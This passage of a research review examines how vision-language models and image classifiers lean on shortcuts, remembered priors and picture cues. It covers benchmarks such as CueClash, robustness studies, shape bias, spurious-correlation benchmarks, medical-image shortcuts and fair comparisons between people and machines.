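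Sixty people checked samples of the pictures and recognised about 96% to 97% of the shapes. Most of the VLMs named the shape in 10% to 30% of the pictures, and nearly all named the scene more often than the shape. Hemmat and colleagues counted only shapes that a model had recognised when shown alone, so unfamiliarity with the objects can't explain these results. However, the people had seen solved examples first, and the researchers warn against comparing their scores directly with the models' scores. Adding solved examples to the prompt did not reliably help the models.

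An encoder can be sensitive to how parts are arranged, since SigLIP, a type of encoder that Gemma 3 uses, got 78% of the visual anagram pairs right. But the houses in a village, unlike the pieces of an anagram, do not look like parts of an animal.

### Altered versions of familiar things

A vision-language model can answer a question about an image correctly from prior knowledge, without using the image. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of familiar things so that prior knowledge would give the wrong answer. They added a fifth leg to a puma and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked models to count the legs or stripes. They also altered flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, and made grids in which one cell broke the pattern.

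Five leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered ones they averaged 17%, and 76% of their answers matched the usual form, such as four legs or three stripes. Yes-or-no questions about illusions, on which guessing gives 50%, raised that average. On the other six subjects, the models averaged 11%.

Most of the wrong answers matched one remembered number, whereas poor counting would have produced many different wrong numbers. This pattern is much better evidence than varied errors would be that the models recalled a number instead of counting. The encoders again captured information that the answers didn't use, since a simple classifier trained on encoder output could count the legs with 95% accuracy.

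Vo and colleagues then removed the background, leaving only the animal or logo. Accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of usual answers fell from 76% to 35%. As reasoning got longer, accuracy on the questions they examined rose to about 40% and then declined. People also made mistakes on the images, scoring between about 45% and 96% under a time limit.

The problem persisted in GPT-5. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that the model counted correctly in 93% of original images but only 15% of altered ones, giving the usual number in the other 85%. It did far better on the industry part of the test, answering correctly for 85% of the altered images.

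Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, studied when a model goes by the picture and when by its expectation. One of their pictures shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where a model would expect a parrot. They blurred the pictures or added noise, and measured each expectation by the answer that the model preferred without a picture. They then fitted the formula

log-odds of the picture's answer = *a* × log(clarity) − *b* × (strength of expectation) + *c*

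where *a* and *b* are the weights of the two influences and *c* is a constant. Both weights were clearly positive in ten of eleven open models, so a blurred eagle is more likely to become a parrot, and so is an eagle where the model strongly expects a parrot. But the two influences together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in the models' choices. Clarity also mattered in three newer commercial models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

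Cropping the picture to the unexpected object made seven of nine open models less likely to name it. Removing the background had helped in the study by Vo and colleagues, but they kept the whole animal whose legs the model had to count, while a crop to the eagle also removes the pirate. Vankadaru and DuTell found no edit of a clear picture that made models rely on it more often. Strengthening the parts of the network that carry the picture's evidence corrected at most a third of the cases in which models had answered from expectation instead.

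Vision-language models can also rely on accompanying text instead of the picture. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, made the text and picture disagree and varied how reliable each was. An ideal observer would give more weight to the more reliable source. Six VLMs shifted weight toward that source, but by only 11% to 82% of the ideal amount, and many answers copied the text.

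### Spatial relations in CueClash

A model that does use the image can still make mistakes by treating it as flat. *CueClash* (Dan, November 2026) tested this with rendered scenes. Each scene shows four to eight coloured cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones on a grey floor, and comes with a statement that the model has to judge true or false. The statements cover five relations, each with a cue that a model might use if it treated the image as flat.

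| Relation | True in the scene if | Cue in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Closer | A is nearer the camera than B | A covers more pixels |
| Taller | A is taller than B | A is taller in pixels |
| Touching | The surfaces of A and B meet | Their visible areas are within 3 pixels |
| Between | C is close to the line from A to B on the floor | C is close to that line in the picture |
| Fits | The gap between B and C is at least as wide as A | The gap is at least as wide in pixels |

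In scenes with randomly placed objects, the cues for the last four relations are right 82% to 99% of the time. A model could do well by using them, just as a classifier can identify cows by the grass behind them. Dan chose the scenes so that each cue is right for exactly half of the true statements and half of the false ones. A model that used only the cue would score 50%, with a shortcut gap (accuracy when the cue is right minus accuracy when it is wrong) of 100 points.

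One statement is that a pink cube would fit through the gap between a purple cylinder and an orange sphere. In the picture, the cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap is 60, so the cube looks more than twice as wide as the gap. On the floor, the cube measures 1.12 units and the gap 1.85, so the cube would fit easily.

The cube is 1.12 units wide and spans 132 pixels in the image, or about 118 pixels per unit. The gap is 1.85 units wide and spans 60 pixels, or about 32 per unit. The scales differ because the cube is nearer the camera and the gap runs at a slant, which makes it look narrower. A model therefore has to correct both pixel widths before comparing them. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that the cube did not fit. When they were also given a map of the scene from above, all three answered that it did.

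Dan made three sets of 600 statements, easy, medium and hard, and ran the three models on them with little reasoning. The models' gaps ranged from 18 to 37 points. The table gives the results for the medium set.

| | Accuracy | Shortcut gap, all relations | Gap without *touching* and *between* | Gap for *fits* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86% | 21 points | 12 points | 32 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 35 points | 27 points | 65 points |
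| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82% | 25 points | 21 points | 45 points |

GPT-5.5 judged 96% of the statements correctly when the cue pointed to the right answer and 61% when it pointed to the wrong one. On the *fits* statements with a wrong cue, it scored 33%, below the 50% expected from guessing. For *closer* statements, the models' accuracy was about the same with right and wrong cues, so they did not use an object's larger size in the image as a sign that it was nearer.

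Results for two of the relations are hard to interpret because their wrong-cue statements also differ in another way. For *touching*, a third object hides the point of contact in every picture where the cue is wrong, and Dan does not show that anyone could work out the answer from such a picture. For *between*, all the false statements with a wrong cue involve an object only slightly too far from the line. A model that applies the word "between" a little more loosely would get these wrong even if it located every object correctly. Without these two relations, the gaps across the three sets ranged from 7 to 29 points.

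The *fits* result does not have this weakness. Dan adjusted it for how close each case was to the limit, how much was hidden, how crowded the scene was and similar differences. The gaps shrank to 24 points for Opus 5.5, 56 for GPT-5.5 and 29 for Gemini, but all remained clearly above zero.

### Finding the step that fails

To answer a *fits* question, a model has to measure the objects in the picture, turn these measurements into distances on the floor, and compare the distances. Dan supplied the results of the earlier steps as text to see when the errors disappeared. A simple program applied the rules to the same text, which showed whether the text contained enough information. With pixel measurements and each object's distance from the camera, for instance, the program got 97% of the *fits* answers right.

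| Input | Opus 5.5, gap for *fits* | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 32 | 65 | 45 |
| Picture and pixel measurements | 15 | 68 | 42 |
| Pixel measurements without the picture | −3 | 42 | 18 |
| Picture, pixel measurements and camera distances | 10 | 17 | 20 |
| Positions on the floor, without the picture | 0 | 0 | −2 |

When given positions on the floor, the models answered 92% to 96% of all the statements correctly. When the question also defined each relation exactly, they answered 99% to 100% correctly and the gap disappeared. The models could therefore compare distances once they had them, so most of the *fits* failure occurred in working out the layout of the scene from the picture.

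Different models benefited most from different information. Adding pixel measurements to the picture did not help GPT-5.5, but its gap fell from 68 to 17 points when it also received the camera distances. Opus 5.5 improved most with the pixel measurements. Gemini did much better when it received the same measurements without the picture. Dan suggests that the picture may partly override the text, the reverse of what happened with the five-legged puma.

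The *between* errors had a different cause and were partly about language rather than space. Even with positions on the floor, gaps of 10 to 28 points remained for this relation and disappeared only when the question defined the word.

More reasoning reduced the *fits* gap by 15 to 22 points but did not remove it. For Opus 5.5, the gap fell from 32 to 10 points. GPT-5.5's accuracy on the wrong-cue statements rose from 33% to 57%, so it scored below chance only when it reasoned little. Gemini's improvement may have been due to chance. Most of the remaining problem may be that the models reason from a wrong layout, which thinking longer cannot correct, but Dan did not test how high effort changed the layouts.

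Grok 4.7 behaved much like the three models above. Five others, including Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 27B, never scored above 68%, even with positions on the floor. Dan does not interpret their gaps because their errors may come from weak reasoning about the relations in general.

In the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B, a simple classifier-like probe could accurately recover the objects' depths from the language model's activity, but the maps the model drew kept only a quarter of the true depth relative to width. As with the circles and crossing lines, the information reached the language model, which used it poorly. However, this model also failed with positions on the floor, so its weak point may differ from that of the three commercial models.

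### How much people correct for depth

Dan also asked the models to draw each scene from above. The drawings mostly put the objects in the right order from near to far, but squeezed the distances between them in that direction. A flat picture does the same, so Dan measured how much of the squeezing each model had undone:

constancy index = ln(*m* ÷ *c*) ÷ ln(1 ÷ *c*)

*m* is the depth-to-width ratio of the model's map divided by the true ratio, and *c* is the same figure for a map copied straight from the picture. The index is 0 for such a copy and 1 for a perfect map. In the medium set, *c* was typically 0.61, and *m* was typically 0.83 for the maps by Opus 5.5. These typical values give an index of ln(0.83 ÷ 0.61) ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.61), or about 0.62.

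The median index across scenes was 0.60 for Opus 5.5, 0.07 for Gemini and −0.01 for GPT-5.5. In the hard set, the medians were 0.63, 0.37 and 0.12. GPT-5.5's maps were therefore close to copies of the picture.

People also correct for depth only in part. When they use one eye to judge the shape of an object lying on the ground, their answers fall roughly midway between its true shape and its shape on the retina. Dan's reading of an earlier experiment with real scenes gives an index of about 0.5, close to that of Opus 5.5. A model that answered as people do would therefore probably show some gap, although correct answers would show none. Dan collected no human answers for the CueClash pictures, so nobody knows how large a gap people would show on them.

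The maps are also weak evidence about why a particular answer is wrong. On the *fits* statements with a wrong cue, errors in a model's map hardly predicted errors in its answers. Squeezed depth and wrong answers may both come from the model relying on the picture, without one causing the other.

### The check on photographs

Rendered blocks on a grey floor lack most of the cues people use to judge depth in a photograph. Dan therefore reanalysed CV-Bench, an existing test of indoor and street scenes. One task is to identify which of two marked objects is nearer the camera. In 85% of its 600 pictures, the nearer object is the one lower in the frame.

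On the 88 pictures where this cue is wrong, accuracy was 10 points lower for Opus 5.5, 18 for GPT-5.5 and 22 for Gemini. Their overall scores of 95% to 98% don't show this drop. The figures imply that the models were right on about 77% to 90% of the 88 pictures and almost always right on the rest. In a second task, the models had to judge which of two objects was nearer to a third. Their accuracy was 19 to 48 points lower when the object that looked nearer in the picture was actually farther away.

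The pictures where the cue misleads may also be harder for other reasons, so Dan treats these gaps as an upper limit on the cue's influence. In a small set of renders with some objects on pedestals, the models got 15 or 16 of the 16 cases right where the lower object was farther away. They can evidently ignore height in the frame when the supports are easy to see, and the errors in the photographs may come from scenes where the supports are hard to see.

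### Easy questions asked repeatedly

CueClash required constructing scenes in which a common cue fails. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind published the same month, contains 544 questions that people find easy but models sometimes get wrong. The questions come in groups of four close variants, some in text alone and some with pictures. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

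The top five of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Their average fell to 86% when each had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. A model that counts the mugs in a picture correctly once may fail on the next try or on a similar picture.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, a share that depends partly on how many of the questions involve pictures. Kelly and colleagues built the groups from questions that at least one of five models had failed, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Additional reasoning helped much less with the visual questions than with those about text and symbols.

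## How far the results hold for photographs and systems in use

Dan tested whether the depth errors in CueClash also appear in photographs, but most synthetic tests lack this check. People choosing or repairing a model usually want to know more than its synthetic score, such as whether it will work on photographs from a new source. Researchers have tested several inferences people draw from these scores, and many are weaker than they seem.

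### From artificial changes to natural ones

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to find out whether models that withstand artificial changes also withstand natural ones. For the artificial conditions, they altered existing photographs with noise, blur, simulated weather, painted styles or tiny changes designed to fool the model. The natural conditions used unaltered pictures, including ImageNetV2 (a second test set gathered by ImageNet's original procedure), ObjectNet, video frames, and photographs that an earlier group had selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

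A model with higher ImageNet accuracy usually does better on other sets too, so a higher score on changed images does not by itself show that a training method made the model more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore subtracted the score that a model's ordinary accuracy predicts:

effective robustness = accuracy on the changed images − accuracy expected from the model's ordinary score

The expected accuracy comes from a line fitted to 78 models trained without any special method. Suppose the line predicts 70% on the changed images for a model that scores 80% on ordinary ones, and 81% for a model that scores 90%. If the first model scores 75% on the changed images, its effective robustness is +5 points. If the second scores 76%, its effective robustness is −5 points, even though it is more accurate than the first on those images.

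Effective robustness to artificial changes hardly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for noise, blur and similar corruptions, and −0.05 for tiny changes designed to fool the model. Robustness to some artificial changes, such as brightness and blur, was a better predictor, but training on those changes did not make models substantially more robust on ImageNetV2.

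Training for robustness can also lower accuracy too much. Models trained to resist tiny changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos, in a test that used the worst frame near each starting frame. But the ResNet-50 versions lost less accuracy than expected because they had less to begin with, and they were still 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than a ResNet-50 without the special training.

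Training on more varied data was the only approach that helped with several kinds of natural change, but it did not always work. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the accuracy loss from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Training a ResNet-101 on 300 million images did not help.

The clearest exception was ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Training on artificially distorted pictures gave one model an effective robustness of 11.2 points on this set. A model trained to resist tiny changes reached 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate on the renditions than its ordinary counterpart. One likely reason is that a painting or a toy lacks the object's usual surface, and these training methods make a network depend less on fine surface detail. Robustness to artificial changes may therefore carry over best when the natural change removes a cue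 that the network has learned to depend on less.

Artificial tests look better in a later study, *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024), which compared 48 ResNet-50 models that differed only in their training. Accuracy on a set of ten artificial corruptions had an average correlation of 0.83 with accuracy on most of the other tests, but the figure for ordinary ImageNet accuracy was almost as high, at 0.79. These are raw accuracies, so much of the agreement may only reflect better models doing better on every test. Taori and colleagues' measure removes that effect.

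Neither study provides much evidence about planted cues, because noise and blur degrade the whole picture, while a test with a coloured square or a watermark concerns one specific cue. A planted-cue test can predict failures only where that cue, or something like it, occurs.

### Whether shape bias predicts accuracy

Geirhos and colleagues' 2018 paper encouraged the view that a more human-like preference for shape would make networks more accurate and robust. Gavrikov and Keuper's 48 networks are a good test of this idea because they all have the same architecture and none learned from data outside ImageNet. Some were trained on painted pictures, some on distorted pictures, some on images with tiny changes designed to fool them, and some without labels.

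Shape bias fell steadily as accuracy on ordinary photographs rose. Networks with a higher shape bias were somewhat more accurate on sketches, paintings and other renditions. Among the networks trained to resist tiny changes to an image, those with a shape bias of about 50% did best on renditions and resisted such changes best.

Gavrikov and Keuper also measured how well each network recognised photographs filtered to keep only coarse forms or only fine detail. People can hardly recognise pictures that contain only fine detail, but networks that could recognise some of them did better on nearly every test except resistance to tiny changes. Even the best of these networks recognised an average of only 9% of the pictures from fine detail alone. No single measure explained performance on all the tests, and some of the less human-like networks were among the more accurate.

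Kim and colleagues found that the correlation between shape bias and ImageNet accuracy can be positive or negative, depending on which models are compared. Among 32 versions of ResNet-50 with different training, the more accurate ones had a lower shape bias, as Gavrikov and Keuper had found. Among different architectures trained with the same method, the more accurate networks had a higher shape bias.

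Both results can be true because shape bias is a ratio. Training and architecture can change the ratio for different reasons, as three invented networks show:

| Network | Shape named | Texture named | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15% | 45% | 25% | 76% |
| Same design, trained to resist tiny changes | 12% | 12% | 50% | 60% |
| Better design, standard training | 30% | 45% | 40% | 82% |

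The special training doubles the shape bias even though the network gives fewer shape answers, because the number of texture answers drops by much more. The better design raises the shape bias by increasing the number of shape answers. Shape bias therefore appears to go with lower accuracy if you compare the top two rows, but with higher accuracy if you compare the first and last.

Twelve of Kim and colleagues' 32 networks had been trained to resist tiny changes, enough to strongly influence the correlation. The same problem appears more directly in another experiment, in which they gradually reduced the precision of the numbers stored in several networks from 32 bits each to 2. Accuracy on ImageNet fell, and so did sensitivity to both outlines and textures, but shape bias on the 2018 images rose. The rise in shape bias therefore did not mean that the networks had become more sensitive to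 shape.

The ratio is probably only part of the explanation. Hermann and colleagues' experiments with blur and crops suggest that training that weakens texture can reduce accuracy even if the network really does use shape more.

On Kim and colleagues' own images, which show one cue at a time, the reversal disappeared. Shape preference rose with accuracy in both comparisons, and across the versions of ResNet-50, sensitivity to both shape and texture also rose with accuracy. This fits the idea that better networks are better at recognising every kind of cue. But these are correlations between finished networks, so a developer can't infer from them whether making a particular network rely more on shape would make it more accurate.

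### When benchmarks disagree

Developers also use synthetic sets to choose among methods for preventing shortcuts, which is safe only if a method that wins on one set also does well on others. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results and found that the winning method on one set often does not do well on others. The best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in varied contexts. Across all the methods, scores on these two sets were negatively correlated.

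The scores are accuracies on the worst group, such as water birds on land. They varied by similar amounts on both sets, with standard deviations of 6.2 points on Waterbirds and 5.8 on NICO++. So the disagreement does not seem to arise because every method does about equally well on one set, which would leave the order to chance. Small differences in procedure may matter too, since another method came first on Waterbirds in the results Bell and colleagues reported for the rest of their study.

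They propose three requirements for a useful benchmark:

- An ordinary network must do clearly worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods must get different scores.
- The benchmark should agree most with other benchmarks that pose a similar problem.

The last requirement needs a way to tell how similar two problems are. Bell and colleagues train one network in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on rare groups, so that the false cue becomes less useful. They then compare how probable each network considers the correct labels of the worst group:

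*K* = log(probability under the reweighted network ÷ probability under the ordinary network)

A high *K* means that the false cue causes much of the difficulty. *K* was 2.39 for CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, and 1.32 for Waterbirds. When Bell and colleagues altered Waterbirds, *K* rose as they strengthened the link between bird and background and fell as they added noise to the backgrounds, as expected.

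For NICO++, *K* was −0.47, so reweighting made the correct labels of the worst group less probable. Evidently, something other than the false cue made that set hard. This would explain why methods designed to counter false cues ranked so differently there, and suggests that the two benchmarks measure different things that go by the same name.

A benchmark based on the nine-class photographs of Xiao and colleagues failed all three requirements, partly because an ordinary network did almost equally well on every group. The benchmark is therefore a poor way to rank methods, but its failure doesn't affect Xiao and colleagues' own finding about random backgrounds.

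Bell and colleagues recommend that developers calculate *K* for their own data and use the method that performed best on the benchmark with the closest value. This approach gave the best or joint best result on five of eight test sets when compared with choosing by average performance across all benchmarks or only the valid ones. The gains were mostly small. The study used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, to represent a practical problem, and worst-group accuracy there rose from 58.7% to 59.3%. *K* was also low on Dollar Street, so methods against false cues may be the wrong choice for it. The approach also requires labels for the false cue, which developers often lack.

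### Everyday, medical and satellite images

In cue-conflict tests, shape counts as the human-like cue because the images show everyday objects. Whether shape is also the most useful cue depends on what the images show. Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from five collections each of everyday photographs, medical images, and satellite and aerial images. They used a ResNet-50 throughout.

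The collections have different numbers of classes, so the same drop in accuracy can mean different things. Burgert and colleagues put the results on a common scale:

share kept = (accuracy on altered images − chance) ÷ (accuracy on originals − chance)

If accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, a network with two classes keeps half of its margin over chance, which is 50%. A network with ten classes keeps three quarters of its margin, because chance is 10%.

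As in the comparison with people, networks for everyday photographs depended most on local shape and little on texture or colour. Networks for satellite images depended less on local shape and much more on texture in all five collections. They also lost accuracy without colour. This makes sense for classes such as fields and residential areas, which have a characteristic pattern but no fixed outline.

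Medical networks depended more on colour on average, but results differed widely between image collections. Turning the images grey reduced performance considerably on most collections but made no difference for chest X-rays, which are already grey. Weakening texture had a moderate effect on performance for tissue slides and blood cells, and little effect for retinas and skin lesions. The average therefore reflects the choice of collections more than medicine as a whole, and it gives no information about radiology.

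The comparison is also limited by the method, because shuffling does not remove the same amount of useful shape from each kind of image. Cutting an elephant into 36 pieces destroys its outline, but a field cut the same way still looks like a field. This difference is also part of the finding, since outlines carry less information about land use than about animals. A satellite model with a strong shape bias would make too little use of a good cue.

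A model's heavy reliance on colour can be sound or unsound. Colour may show the disease in a stained tissue slide, but in a photograph of a skin lesion it may come from a doctor's pen. Removing all colour from the image doesn't distinguish these cases, so a more specific test is necessary.

### Shortcuts confirmed in medical models

Janizek and colleagues ran such a test on skin lesions. They first checked their method on pictures of simple objects, then applied it to OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, an open vision-language model, asking it whether lesions were malignant. The concepts that raised the model's probability of "malignant" included "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin). The photographs that best matched these concepts actually showed blue or purple ink marks made by doctors.

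The method predicted that ink would raise the model's estimated probability of malignancy for patients with darker skin whether or not the prompt included solved examples, but for patients with lighter skin only without examples. Janizek and colleagues tested this by drawing purple dots on pictures of plain skin generated by another AI model. The results matched the prediction, including the lack of effect for lighter skin with examples. This is stronger evidence than a general finding that ink matters, because a flaw in the drawn dots would probably have affected all the conditions.

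The same study found that a related model gave lower probabilities of malignancy for skin on faces, necks and scalps than for plain skin. This compared different sets of generated pictures, which may also have differed in other ways. For chest X-rays, the method suggested that a model relied on pacemaker wires and ECG leads, which show that a doctor already suspected illness. Janizek and colleagues inferred this from the X-rays that best matched the concept "wiring", which is weaker evidence than a test that adds or removes a wire.

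These experiments confirm that a trained model uses a shortcut, but not that this happens in a clinic. OpenFlamingo is a research model, and dots on generated skin cannot show how many real patients would get a different diagnosis. The ink also does not explain the result that prompted the study, which was that solved examples made the model more accurate for darker skin and less accurate for lighter skin. Ink is one difference between the groups, and there may be many others.

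Some shortcuts cause errors on real patients' scans. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* describes earlier work on diagnosing collapsed lungs. Many X-rays in the popular training collections were taken after treatment, when the patient already had a chest drain. Models learned to rely on the drain and were less accurate for untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

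That paper's experiments fall between synthetic tests and clinical use. The researchers added false cues to the training data for chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, and also used synthetic brain scans. They further trained a "teacher" network on a small set free of the false cue, then used it to guide a "student" network that learned from the full, corrupted set. In many cases the student did about as well as a network trained on clean data, even on images from other sources. The medical images are much closer to practice than handwritten digits, but the researchers knew which cue they had planted, and a hospital would have to assemble the clean set without that knowledge.

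### Fair comparisons between people and machines

Many synthetic tests also compare a model's score with a human one, and readers may infer from equal scores that the model and people use the same strategies. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that unequal scores often don't reflect a deep difference, though readers may infer one. Performance is what a system does in a test, and competence is what it knows or is able to do. Babies, for example, know something about gravity, since they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, but they still drop their toys because their hands are clumsy.

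Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons fairer:

- Give machines human limits. Elsayed and colleagues searched for small changes that would make networks label a cat as a dog when the networks saw through a model of the human retina. The resulting changes also made people more likely to see a dog in a brief glimpse.
- Give people machine limits. When people had to choose labels for meaningless patterns from ImageNet's list, as networks do, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
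- Adapt the task to each. A test of how rewards affect learning uses stickers for children and money for adults, because the same reward would not mean the same thing to both.

In a later example of giving a model human limits, Wolff and colleagues blurred the test images, which made the model's errors more like people's.

CNNs trained on painted pictures developed a shape bias, which Firestone takes as evidence that CNNs could classify by shape all along and had never needed to. But retraining a whole network doesn't show that the original network could already do this, only that its design can learn to. Experiments that adjust only the last layer, such as Cutler and colleagues' work on rendered objects, are better evidence of what the original network could do, because the features underneath stay the same.

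Firestone cites Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) to show that fair tests can also confirm a difference. In that study, nine CNNs could hardly learn to judge whether two shapes were the same, and the difference from people seemed to remain after every adjustment. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, later trained a ResNet-50 to high accuracy on the original version of these problems with 28,000 pictures, far fewer than the million in the 2018 study. The earlier networks had at most six layers, and the ResNet-50 had already been trained on ImageNet. With only 1,000 pictures, it still found same-or-different problems harder than spatial ones. But Funke and colleagues argue that, because people have a lifetime of practice, this result is weak evidence about how human and machine vision work.

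Other experiments by Funke and colleagues show errors in both directions. In one, a ResNet-50 and people had to tell whether a picture contained a closed contour among shorter open lines. The network scored 99.95% on the standard pictures and people scored 88%. The network's accuracy fell close to guessing when the colour or thickness of the lines changed, so its high score is not good evidence that it follows contours as people do. A BagNet limited to 33-pixel patches, too small to follow a long contour, still scored almost 90%, apparently by finding the loose ends of short lines. The ResNet-50 did not depend heavily on those ends, since it coped with pictures that made the BagNet fail, and it is unclear what it used instead.

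Another experiment removed an apparent difference. Earlier researchers had cropped photographs until people suddenly could no longer recognise the object. At that point, the share of people who recognised it fell by 0.71 on average, while the scores of computer models fell by only 0.14. The crops had been chosen to find the limit for people, however. When Funke and colleagues let a BagNet find its own smallest recognisable crops, its score fell by 0.99. (The two numbers are not quite the same measure. One is a share of people and the other is a single network's probability, which can jump from almost 1 to almost 0.)

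Researchers can also set the human standard too high. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term "anthropofabulation" for when critics score machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Readers would make this error with CueClash if they took a perfect score to be the human score, because people only partly correct for depth.

How much fairness matters depends on the purpose of the test. A psychologist who wants to know whether networks are good models of human vision needs to separate competence from performance. For a patient, performance matters more. A network that could recognise a melanoma but answers according to the ink beside it will still give the wrong diagnosis. Its competence is useful mainly to the developers, who may be able to fix the network by retraining only the last layer.

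### What a test needs to report

Readers need to be able to calculate what a synthetic result means for a system in use. In the example of cows and camels, the rule that mixed both cues scored 95% because the background was right in 95% of the photographs. The rule is 98% accurate when the background is right and 38% accurate when it is wrong, so where the background is right in only 70% of photographs, it scores 80% (0.7 × 98 + 0.3 × 38). A test report therefore has to give accuracy both when the cue is right and when it is wrong, because neither a shape bias nor a shortcut gap is enough for this calculation. It also has to estimate how often the cue will be right where people will use the system, which synthetic images cannot show.

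The calculation assumes that the altered images are as hard as real ones in every other respect. Several details help a reader judge whether they are:

- results for a control alteration that leaves the cue as it was, such as pasting an object onto another background of the same kind
- how well people, or specialists for medical images, recognise the finished pictures, with the viewing time and answer choices they had
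- the exact version of the system, including its prompt and any cropping or resizing, since solved examples in the prompt changed the effect of ink on OpenFlamingo
- after a repair, the results for other known cues as well, because removing one shortcut can expose another

Human scores need similar care. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance in human and machine learning comparison studies* points out that, unlike a person, an algorithm can repeat a task many times without tiring. A report should therefore state how many trials each person completed.

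The most direct check is to test the model on unaltered images from the intended setting where the cue happens to be wrong, such as images of untreated patients with a collapsed lung. If accuracy on these is close to accuracy on the synthetic images with a wrong cue, that supports the synthetic result. Such images are often scarce, so the report should give the number used. With 88 images, as in Dan's check on photographs, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points.
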